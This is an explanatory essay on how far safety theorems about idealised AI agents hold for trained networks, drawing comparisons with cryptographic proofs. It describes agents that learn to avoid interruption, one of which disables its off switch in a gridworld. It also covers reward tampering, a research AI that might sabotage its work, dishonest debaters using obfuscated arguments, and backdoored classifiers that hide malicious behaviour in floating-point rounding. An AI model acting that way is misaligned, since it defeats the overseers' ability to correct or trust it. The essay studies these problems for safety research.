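Although programmers can write down a rule for a counter like the one in hpke-rs, nobody can do so for most of what a trained neural network does. Theorists have therefore proved most of their results about idealised AI systems. How far a theorem applies to a real system depends on which of its conditions a trained network can meet.

### AIXI, an agent outside its own world

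The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a definition of the ideal agent for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It does not know which world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. In the notation of Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, it chooses its action at step k as

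aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers all programs q that fit the actions, observations and rewards in question, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler worlds count for more. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to the final step m, assuming it will also choose well at every later step.

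Suppose only two programs still fit the agent's experience, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, and the agent has one choice left:

| Action | Reward in the simpler world (80%) | Reward in the other world (20%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Right | 7 | 7 | 7 |

AIXI goes left and gets nothing if the longer program is the true one. It is therefore optimal only on average. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent has a higher expected reward when all computable worlds are weighted this way, but another agent may do better in a particular world. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but says it is more a theory than an algorithm.

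AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on how it weights possible worlds. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", which gives a high weight to worlds that withhold all future reward if the agent ever departs from some arbitrary routine. With this prior, AIXI may follow the routine forever and never find out that departing from it would not have ended the rewards.

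No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to know what every possible program outputs, including those that run forever. AIXI's hypotheses contain only computable worlds, so AIXI itself does not appear in them. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. A real AI system runs on a computer that is part of the world it acts on. They use the term "embedded agency" for the problem of describing such a system.

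The model also omits the reward channel. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, note that reinforcement learning theory puts the mechanism that provides rewards outside the agent's environment. In practice, a computer stores the rewards, and a capable agent might find a way to change them. Under AIXI's theorem, this would not be a failure, because the theorem is about collecting reward, not safety.

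*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. In a very simple world that repeats back each bit the agent chooses, there are sequences of actions for which the variant never settles on the right prediction. But an adversary chooses those sequences in the proof, and the agent might never produce them itself. Another version, reflective AIXI, can include agents like itself among its hypotheses, but still needs unlimited computing power.

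A trained network has limited computing power and data, and training does not search every possible program. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large network to predict internet text can be viewed as a limited approximation of AIXI's predictor. They consider the arguments for extending today's methods in this direction incomplete and inconclusive.

### Learning not to avoid the off switch

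An agent that earns rewards by working may learn to avoid people who switch it off. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for learning methods that do not have this effect.

One of their examples amounts to a world with two rooms. In Room 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to Room 2 for a reward of 1. Moving back from Room 2 also earns 1, but if an operator interrupts the agent there, it has to take an action that earns nothing. Each reward counts half as much as one a step earlier. The choices in Room 1 are worth:

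- **Moving back and forth without interruptions:** 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2
- **Staying in Room 1:** 0.9 × 2 = 1.8
- **Moving, if the operator interrupts at least half the visits to Room 2:** at most 1.75

An agent that treats interruptions as part of the world will therefore stay in Room 1, where nobody interrupts it.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods that keep a table with the estimated long-term value of each action in each state. After every step, they move the latest estimate towards

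reward + γ × (estimated value of the next action)

where γ, the discount factor, is ½ in this example. Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually takes next, even if an operator forced it, so it learns to avoid Room 2. Q-learning uses the best action available, whatever the agent does, so interruptions do not lower its estimate for Room 2. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They also showed that a small change gives Sarsa the same property.

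The theorem requires a finite world in which the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Constant interruptions could prevent this, so the off switch must sometimes fail. Under one schedule the proof allows, the agent still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong also assume the designers have chosen the right rewards for the task.

Large networks meet few of these conditions. They cannot visit every state, and they do not store each estimate separately, so correcting one estimate can change others. Developers also commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which learn from the actions the system actually takes, as Sarsa does. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all methods of this kind can easily be made safe to interrupt.

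In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues tested the theorem's prediction on small neural networks. The agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing a point for each step. One cell on the way had a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. The agent could prevent this by taking a detour to press a button. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not learn to press it, which is what the theorem predicts.

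The researchers had to modify Rainbow to get this result. When an interruption replaced the agent's chosen action, their program had to learn from the action carried out rather than the one chosen. They also turned off a standard feature that would have made Rainbow learn partly from its own behaviour, as Sarsa does. The prediction held for a network that did not meet the theorem's conditions, but only in a tiny world and with these modifications.

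### Corrigibility

Interruptibility is one part of corrigibility. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed five requirements for such a system. It must shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the off switch, not try to get the switch pressed, build only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

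The off-switch game, an early result by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows that an agent will accept shutdown if its goal is to do what a person wants but it is unsure what that is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that this assumes the agent is already trying to serve the person, and getting an agent to do that is a difficult open problem.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) avoids that assumption by giving the agent five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights chosen so that no gain on the task can outweigh a safety violation. Nayebi proved that in a single round, an agent that perfectly maximises this sum always waits for approval,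 leaves the off switch alone and sends only true messages.

A network would have to learn these scores from data and would make mistakes. Nayebi therefore also proved a version with errors:

probability of a violation ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

C is smaller when the weights leave wider safety margins. The abstract describes the scoring error as a mean squared error, which developers can estimate by testing. But the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all possible histories. A network can be accurate on average but badly wrong in a rare situation that tests on a sample may never include.

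As stated, the theorem for many rounds covers only extremely short-sighted agents, because it also requires each safety margin to be larger than 2Bγ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor and B is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the largest possible task reward. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is always smaller than that score's weight, and B is more than four times that weight, since the three scores with higher priority all have larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent would value a reward one step away at less than 12% of an immediate one. Leike and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99.

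Nayebi also proved that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Debate

People may need to judge answers they could not work out themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge.

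Suppose Alice gives a false total for a list of 1,048,576 numbers. Bob disputes it, so Alice has to give a total for each half. Either at least one of these is wrong or they don't add up to her original total. Bob picks a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up. The 2018 theorem generalises this idea. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little computing power can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take far too long.

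Real debaters have limited computing power too, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number has no factors between 2 and its square root. Bob can quickly show that the number is not prime, so he knows the claim is false. But when Alice splits the range in two, Bob cannot tell which half contains a factor without factoring the number. The difficulty of factoring, which protects RSA keys, therefore prevents him from locating the error in her argument. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments arose in early debate experiments without anyone planning them.

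*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the debate so that Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the factoring example, Bob can give the claim about each range a probability slightly below 1.

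The theorem guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses, if the argument is stable. An argument is stable, roughly, if tiny changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims cannot reverse its conclusion. The theorem does not guarantee a win for an honest prover whose only argument is as fragile as the one about factors, even if the conclusion is true.

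These guarantees are about strategies, not networks. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that a 2024 debate theorem by the same three researchers requires the honest side to succeed against every possible opponent, however powerful. But training tests a network only against the opponents it faces.

In 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out what else a developer would have to show. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument that the system is safe depends on four claims:

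1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The system does not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The company can tolerate occasional errors.

Debate theorems mainly support the second claim. The first depends on training exploring enough strategies to find the good ones, even if the system would prefer to avoid them. To support the third, the sketch proposes continuing to train the system while it is in use. The fourth requires that the system be used only for work where a few wrong answers do little harm.

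### Bayesian limits on harm

Another approach is to estimate the risk of each action before an AI system takes it. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues derived such estimates in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their ideal system is a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a probability for each of many theories about the world and updates these probabilities as data arrive.

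The reasoner does not know which theory is true, but it is unlikely ever to come close to ruling out the true one. If it initially gives the true theory a probability of w, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that this probability never falls below δ × w, however much data arrives. For example, if w is 10% and δ is 1%, there is at least a 99% chance that the true theory's probability never falls below 0.1%. A cautious system can therefore check every theory with a probability of at least 0.1% and block an action if any of them predicts too much harm.

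This guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list from the start. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded system cannot meet this condition exactly, because it is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete description of it. The guarantee also requires the reasoner to calculate its probabilities exactly, which is usually infeasible. A neural network can be trained to estimate them, and its estimates should improve with more computation, but the theorem does not bound a given network's error. If the true theory is the only one that predicts disaster, the system may ignore it when the network gives it a probability of 0.01% instead of the correct 0.1%.

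In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose building such a system, which they call Scientist AI. It would develop theories and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, and could act as a safety check on other AI systems.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A developer could also leave the network unexplained and check what it produces. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods with three components:

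- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

One example is a language model that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to behave like the C program and to be free of certain kinds of vulnerability. The world model describes the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. If the verifier can prove that a translation meets the specification, it does not matter how the language model produced it. Other examples are much more ambitious, such as a system that designs interventions to stabilise the climate.

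The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a plan that provably meets its specification according to the model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the plan should stay safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the probability of error is 0.1% per step, the probability of no errors is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models of the world for open-ended tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes them explicit.

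Cryptographers have begun to define AI security in a similar way. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) treat an AI system as an oracle made of two algorithms, one that learns from data and one that answers questions. An attacker wins their security game by getting an answer that fails a test for being helpful and harmless. The definition works for any network, but it needs such a test. They acknowledge that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for general-purpose systems.

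### What each theorem requires of the network

| What the network must do | Results | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Be the ideal object | AIXI's optimality; safely interruptible Q-learning; Nayebi's single-round theorem without errors; the 2018 debate theorem | Real networks have limited computing power and experience, and make errors |
| Approximate the ideal object | Nayebi's theorems with errors; prover-estimator debate; Bayesian limits on harm | Developers cannot yet measure how close a large network is in the worst case |
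| Have its outputs checked | Guaranteed Safe AI | Someone has to supply an accurate world model and specification |

Approximation is useful only if the theorem specifies how the guarantee weakens as errors grow and someone can measure those errors. Nayebi's single-round theorem gives a formula for this weakening, but the formula depends on a worst-case error that ordinary testing cannot establish. The Bayesian result has no term for the network's own errors.

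Checking an AI system's outputs avoids both problems, and it already works where people can state exactly what they want. When Claude wrote proofs about open-source libraries, the proof assistant Rocq checked each one, so no theorem about Claude was needed.

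## Where have guarantees about learned systems failed in practice?

Researchers have proved guarantees about particular trained networks and the procedures that train them, as well as about idealised agents. Two kinds of guarantee about trained networks have failed on real computers. One is that small changes to an image will not change how a network classifies it. The other is a limit on how much a trained network can reveal about any one person in its training data.

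### Rounding errors in verified networks

An image classifier may mistake one digit for another after changes too small for a person to notice. A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that no such change to a given image exists. If each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, the verifier might try to prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Nobody could test every such image, so the verifier treats the network as a formula and works out how much its outputs can change.

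The formula is about real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

because the format has no way to represent 2²⁴ + 1. The 64-bit format gives the right answer, 1. So does the 32-bit format if the computer subtracts first and then adds the 1. A network adds up long lists of numbers, and different chips and software add them in different orders.

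Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to find counterexamples to a verifier's proofs. They darkened an image until the verifier, MIPVerify, could only just prove it safe. They then found the nearby image that came closest to getting a different label, and made tiny random changes to its pixels until the running network mislabelled it. They tried this on 32 images from each of two standard datasets, with five ways of computing the network's outputs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a mislabelled image within the range MIPVerify had declared safe. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

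Another verifier, CROWN, uses looser bounds and is sometimes inconclusive. It could not prove any of the darkened images safe, so this attack did not fool it. Jia and Rinard did fool CROWN with a network they designed for the purpose.

The darkened images were already very close to the boundary between two labels, so these counterexamples matter little in everyday use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that an attacker who supplies the network can do much more by adding a neuron that calculates a sum like the one above. The neuron's output depends on the machine, and the attacker can use it to switch the rest of the network between normal and malicious behaviour. One of their networks classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor (GPU), classified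 98.11% correctly when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations to see which would detect the hidden behaviour:

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| A different precision from the verifier's | 10 of 10 |
| A different order of addition (easy to detect) | 0 of 10 |
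| A different order of addition (harder) | 6 of 10 |
| A different order of addition (hardest) | 10 of 10 |

The hardest version never activated in the eight computing environments the researchers tried, because few orders of addition trigger it. They still count it as a failure, since a proof of safety should cover every order that might occur.

A verifier with perfect precision would not help, because the deployed network would still round. If the verifier is given the exact precision and order of operations on the deployed machine, existing methods can give a valid guarantee. Otherwise it has to allow for every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is computationally infeasible in general. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting networks to coarser numbers, so that rounding the outputs removes any differences between machines.

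### One prompt, several answers

Rounding also affects language models. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Even if it always picks the most probable token, rounding can lead it to give different answers to the same prompt.

The main cause of this nondeterminism is that the number of requests a service handles together varies with demand, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A common explanation is that GPUs finish parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

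*LLM-42* (2026) explains how batching can change a model's answer. Services process several users' requests in one batch, and GPU software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the resulting rounding difference can determine which one the model picks. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so answers to the same prompt may then diverge completely.

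Thinking Machines Lab published software that does arithmetic in the same order for every batch size, and used it to make one model, Qwen3-8B, fully repeatable. *DiFR* (2025) notes that this works only if the model, software and hardware all stay the same. Repeatability is harder in models that send each token through only a few of many specialised subnetworks. Each subnetwork has limited capacity, so a token's route can depend on other users' requests.

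A theorem that treats a language model as a function from prompts to answers leaves out the other requests in the batch, which can also affect the answer. A safety test that records one answer to each prompt has the same limitation.

### When the noise does not hide the data

A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result:

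P(result with the data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the data) + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.21, including someone's data can make a result at most about 1.23 times as likely, apart from δ. Programs provide this guarantee by limiting each person's influence on the result and adding random noise.

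In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that the low-order bits of floating-point noise can leak the data. Suppose, for simplicity, that a program adds noise to a count of patients before publishing it, and that the noise can only be −0.6, −0.2, 0.3 or 0.9. If the true count is 10, the program may publish 10.3, which it could never publish if the count were 11. Real programs can generate far more noise values, but their possible outputs still have gaps, which can fall in different places for different data.

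An ordinary bug can do more damage. Timothy Stevens and colleagues published a training method called Backpropagation Clipping, with code that trained an accurate digit classifier at a claimed ε of 0.21. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) checked this claim in *Debugging Differential Privacy* by attacking the code. They trained 100,000 networks on the standard data and another 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled image. They then used how well each network fitted that image to guess whether the network had been trained on it. They guessed "yes" for 4,922 of the networks trained on the image and 174 of the others.

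The ratio was about 28, far above the permitted 1.23. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was almost certainly above 2.79. The code had divided by the batch size one time too many, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began correcting the noise, which makes the classifier much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other privacy software.

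### Shuffled data and independent sampling

A more widespread failure involves DP-SGD, the standard method for training networks with differential privacy. DP-SGD trains in steps, each using a small batch of examples. For each example, the program calculates a gradient, which describes how to adjust the network to do better on that example, and shortens the gradient if its length exceeds a limit. It then sums the batch's gradients and adds noise.

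The usual privacy proof assumes that each batch includes each example independently, with a fixed probability. Most programs instead shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches. Independent sampling is slow with large datasets, and it produces batches of varying size, which are a poor fit for AI hardware. Martín Abadi and colleagues, who introduced the standard analysis in 2016, wrote that they shuffled in practice but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. Many later developers did the same.

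Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the training data include Alice's record or a blank in its place. In the worst case, everyone else's record contributes −1 to its batch and Alice's would contribute +1. With shuffled batches of three, the totals before noise are:

| Batch | With Alice's record | With a blank |
|---|---|---|
| The one with Alice's place | −1 | −2 |
| Every other batch | −3 | −3 |

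The attacker can look for the one batch that does not total −3. Independent sampling makes this test unreliable, because a total of −2 may come from a batch with two other people. It may also never select Alice's record. If each of 10,000 batches includes her record with a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of them does.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) calculates the difference for a single pass through the data in 10,000 steps. It sets δ to one in a million and the noise's standard deviation to half the largest contribution that one example can make.

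| How the program forms batches | ε | e^ε |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | Below 1.96 | About 7 |
| Shuffling | Above 10.994 | Over 59,000 |
| Fixed order, no shuffling | About 10.997 | About 60,000 |

A developer who shuffled the data but used the standard proof would report the first row, even though shuffling would protect people hardly any better than a fixed order. With 2.6 times as much noise, both figures are much lower, but ε is still above 0.26 with shuffling, compared with less than 0.031 with independent sampling.

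Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, looked for this gap in published work. They audited 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image and language models. In two-thirds of them, they found substantially more leakage than the standard proof allows. The largest difference was for a language model with a claimed ε of 3, where they measured 12.73.

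These measurements assume an attacker who can control what the other examples contribute, as in the example with Alice. Against an attacker who could insert only one gradient of their own, the leakage stayed within the claimed limit in every setting tested. Ordinary users of these models may therefore have been in little danger, but a differential privacy guarantee is supposed to hold against even the strongest attacker.

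### Later audits of privacy software

Auditors have since made such checks easier. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs a program twice, on two datasets that differ by one person, and reuses the first run's random choices and noisy results in the second. Any difference between the runs outside the steps that add noise is a sign that data have leaked unprotected. The tool also checks whether the noise is large enough for the difference between the datasets.

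Researchers found 13 violations of differential privacy in 12 open-source libraries. One library removed extreme values but did its calculation on the original data. Another set the noise for part of a linear regression from only the lower end of each variable's range, so it might add no noise if the lower end was zero. A third ran two noisy calculations and counted the privacy loss from only one.

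The researchers stopped testing each program at its first bug, so there may be more bugs. They found no violations in several programs, including Google's clustering software and TensorFlow Privacy, but tests can detect violations only in the datasets and parts of the code they reach.

### What encrypted chatbot traffic reveals

TLS hides the content of a message but not its length. Chatbots make this leak more revealing by sending their answers a few tokens at a time, which lets an eavesdropper record the size and timing of each piece.

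McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this pattern reveals a conversation's topic. They sent 28 language models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, and 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic and tested them on wordings not used in training.

McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers on what share of the target conversations they found and what share of the conversations they flagged were on the target topic, with 100% as a perfect score. The best classifier scored at least 98% for 13 of the models, and 71.2% for the model that was hardest to attack. They also estimated that if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the target topic, an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of the target conversations for 17 models without any false alarms. This is a projection from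 a controlled test on one topic, and real traffic is more varied.

They tested three defences:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random-length text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Fake packets also double or triple the traffic. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral adopted random-length text and that xAI also deployed protections. Some other companies declined to act or did not reply.

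Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service no longer practical, although a score of 92.9% sounds high. Results for four undefended models with scores between 90% and 94% partly support Microsoft's view. If an eavesdropper tried to find a tenth of the target conversations, about 98% or more of the conversations flagged would be false alarms. But for two of the four models, the eavesdropper could still find a twentieth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

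Timing can reveal which prompt a user sent, as well as its topic. Some services answer faster by using a quick method to guess several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks. Passages that are easy to guess therefore arrive in larger bursts. Research quoted by Schneier in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* used these bursts to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. It was right 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the guessing method, when the model was set to give fairly predictable answers.

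### Which failures are peculiar to learned systems?

Most of these failures have close parallels in cryptography. Backpropagation Clipping and the faulty privacy libraries had implementation flaws, which programmers can fix without changing any theorem. Shuffling creates an abstraction gap like the one in SSH, where the proofs started a counter at zero and the protocol did not. Whisper Leak exploits a side channel, as did the attacks that used message lengths to identify which web pages people visited.

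The rounding failures are more specific to learned systems. All floating-point programs round, but most cryptography uses whole numbers, so two correct implementations give identical outputs and a simple test can compare them. By contrast, two machines running the same network can give slightly different outputs, and no specification determines which is right. Training also sets the boundaries between the network's answers without anyone choosing them, and for an input close enough to a boundary, a rounding difference in the last digit can change the answer.

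Hidden behaviour is also harder to find in a network than in ordinary code, because a network's parameters have no individual meanings for a reviewer to check. A very large number such as 2²⁴ might look suspicious, but Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker can disguise extreme values by spreading them over several layers.

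## Does the cryptographic record count against proofs about idealised AI?

The failures in cryptography suggest a general argument against relying on proofs about idealised AI systems:

1. A proof is about a model of a system, not about the system itself.
2. Attackers look for weaknesses that the model leaves out.
3. Deployed systems always differ from their models.
4. Trained networks differ from ideal agents more than cryptographic software differs from its models.
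5. A theorem about an ideal agent therefore gives little assurance about a trained network.

People draw two conclusions from this. The weaker one is that a proof is not enough to show that an AI system is safe, which follows if the premises are true. The stronger one is that such proofs are not worth pursuing. This also assumes that a proof is useless unless it settles the whole question, and the cryptographic record contradicts that assumption.

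Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that the premise about attackers is relevant even to an AI system that nobody is attacking. His dialogue about computer security, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, describes a program that accepts 1,000 bytes of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Given a billion random inputs per second, it would almost certainly not misbehave before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program might still find a bad input on purpose. Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from the search, whatever its motive, because any process that selects strongly for an outcome can reach states the designer never imagined. Training is such a process, since it keeps whatever parameters score well.

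Yudkowsky's remedy is to make the safety argument depend on fewer assumptions. For example, a programmer could hide a file of passwords where attackers are unlikely to find it, but storing only a hash of each password is better because the passwords stay secret even if someone reads the file. Similarly, an AI system could stop after a set amount of self-improvement and wait for approval, so nobody has to assume an operator will react in time. This is advice about which theorems to look for, and it doesn't count against proving them.

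### What are cryptographic proofs worth?

Cryptographers have argued about the value of their own proofs for more than twenty years. Koblitz and Menezes, who began their series of critical papers in 2004, accept that proofs are useful. Proofs force designers to be precise, and they rule out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. Difficulty in proving a step may also point to a real weakness. But Koblitz and Menezes prefer the word "argument" to "proof", because people feel free to question an argument. They quote the cryptographer Victor Shoup, who wrote two decades earlier that a proof rules out essentially all shortcuts, "even ones we have not yet even imagined". They think Shoup has repeatedly turned out to be wrong.

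A proof can even make a design worse. Hugo Krawczyk modified a key-agreement protocol called MQV and left out a check on incoming public keys, because the security proof did not seem to need it. MQV's designers had included the check to stop a known attack. The proof had flaws, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to that attack.

Definitions can also go out of date. The standard definition of a secure signature, from 1984, requires that nobody can forge another person's signature. It does not rule out creating a new key under which another person's existing signature passes verification. In 1984 nobody had a reason to claim someone else's signature as their own. In 2015 researchers found that a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites, was vulnerable to this attack. An attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any website, but Let's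 Encrypt fixed the protocol before using it.

Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) called the first of Koblitz and Menezes's papers "utterly wrong" and argued that rigour matters more in cryptography than in any other field. The attacker acts after the designer has finished and deliberately creates situations the designer did not expect, so the designer's intuition is a poor guide.

Goldreich blames definitions of security for the failures of proven schemes. For example, if a definition requires only that no attacker can work out the key, a scheme that sends every message unencrypted meets it. The proof that it does is valid, but it proves the wrong property, because the definition doesn't require messages to stay secret.

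The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that a valid proof can rest on a bad definition. Goldreich is even more critical of the random-oracle model than Koblitz and Menezes are, and would abolish it because people mistake a useful sanity check for evidence about real schemes. Goldreich also concedes that choosing a suitable model is a matter of intuition. This matters because most of the attacks on proven systems exploited the choice of model.

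### Which assumptions failed?

Koblitz and Menezes quote Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot, who say the real question is how far the properties of a mathematical system carry over to a real one. The table applies this question to nine guarantees.

| Guarantee | Proved property | Assumption that failed | Was it stated? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS with CBC, 2001 | Attackers cannot create messages that the receiver accepts | Encryption adds no padding | In the theorem, but not in the abstract | The same error for every failure |
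| SSH encryption, 2002 | Attackers cannot learn messages by sending altered ciphertexts | Each ciphertext arrives complete | No | Countermeasures and a more realistic model |
| Wi-Fi handshake, 2005 | The session key stays secret | Devices install each key only once | No | Devices refuse to reinstall a key |
| Bluetooth pairing, 2009 | Users can detect an attacker between two devices | Devices compare both coordinates of each point | No | Devices check that points lie on the curve |
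| TLS with CBC, 2011 | Attackers cannot read or alter messages, or learn their length | Errors and timing do not reveal why decryption failed | Yes | Constant-time code, then new encryption modes |
| SSH encryption, 2016 | Attackers cannot read or alter the message stream | Counters start at zero | Only in details missing from the paper | Both sides reset their counters |
| TLS 1.3 with pre-shared keys | Each side reaches the intended partner | Each key has one client and one server | In the model, but not in the standard | Separate keys for each role |
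| Masked programs | No single measurement depends on a secret | Each operation leaks only its own inputs | Yes | Extra instructions to separate operations, with mixed results |
| Private training of networks | The network reveals little about any one person | The program samples each batch independently | Yes | Independent sampling or more noise |

The table supports the first three premises, because in each case a valid proof described something slightly different from the system in use. But it also shows the value of stating assumptions. Three of the nine assumptions were plainly stated, and another three appeared in parts of the analysis where an engineer was unlikely to look. The remaining three were missing, so someone had to compare the whole model with the real protocol to find the problem.

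When an assumption is stated, researchers know where to look for weaknesses. Lucky Thirteen exploited exactly the condition that the 2011 paper on TLS had stated. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) points out that clear assumptions also make it easier to respond to a failure, because people can quickly identify every design that depends on the same assumption. When researchers broke SIDH, a method for post-quantum key exchange, they could immediately report that the attack also broke SIKE, a leading candidate for standardisation.

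Stating an assumption does not ensure that anyone will meet it, as the case of shuffled data in private training showed. Hall and colleagues recommend that AI developers also describe what a guarantee does not cover, in enough detail that anyone who thinks of a new threat can check whether the guarantee covers it. They find that AI researchers have paid less attention to what guarantees leave out than to what they cover.

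Most of the repairs made the system satisfy the condition in its proof, as resetting the counters did for SSH. Even after an attack, the proof gave engineers something definite to aim for. This is hard to reconcile with the strong conclusion.

### Did designs without proofs do better?

The table includes only failures, so it cannot show how often proven designs fail, or whether unproven ones fail more often. Unproven designs have failed too, including PKCS #1 v1.5, the RSA format that Bleichenbacher attacked. Goldreich writes that schemes based on intuition have failed "way more often" than those with clear definitions and rigorous analysis, but gives no figures.

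Figures comparing designs with and without proofs would be hard to interpret anyway, because designs with proofs tend to be newer and experts probably study them more closely. They might have done better even without the proofs. TLS offers a fairer comparison, because the same organisation developed several versions for the same purpose. TLS 1.3 has held up better than its predecessors. Part of the improvement came from dropping old features, which did not require a proof, but the analysis before its release also found specific flaws in the drafts.

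### What could a guarantee about AI cover?

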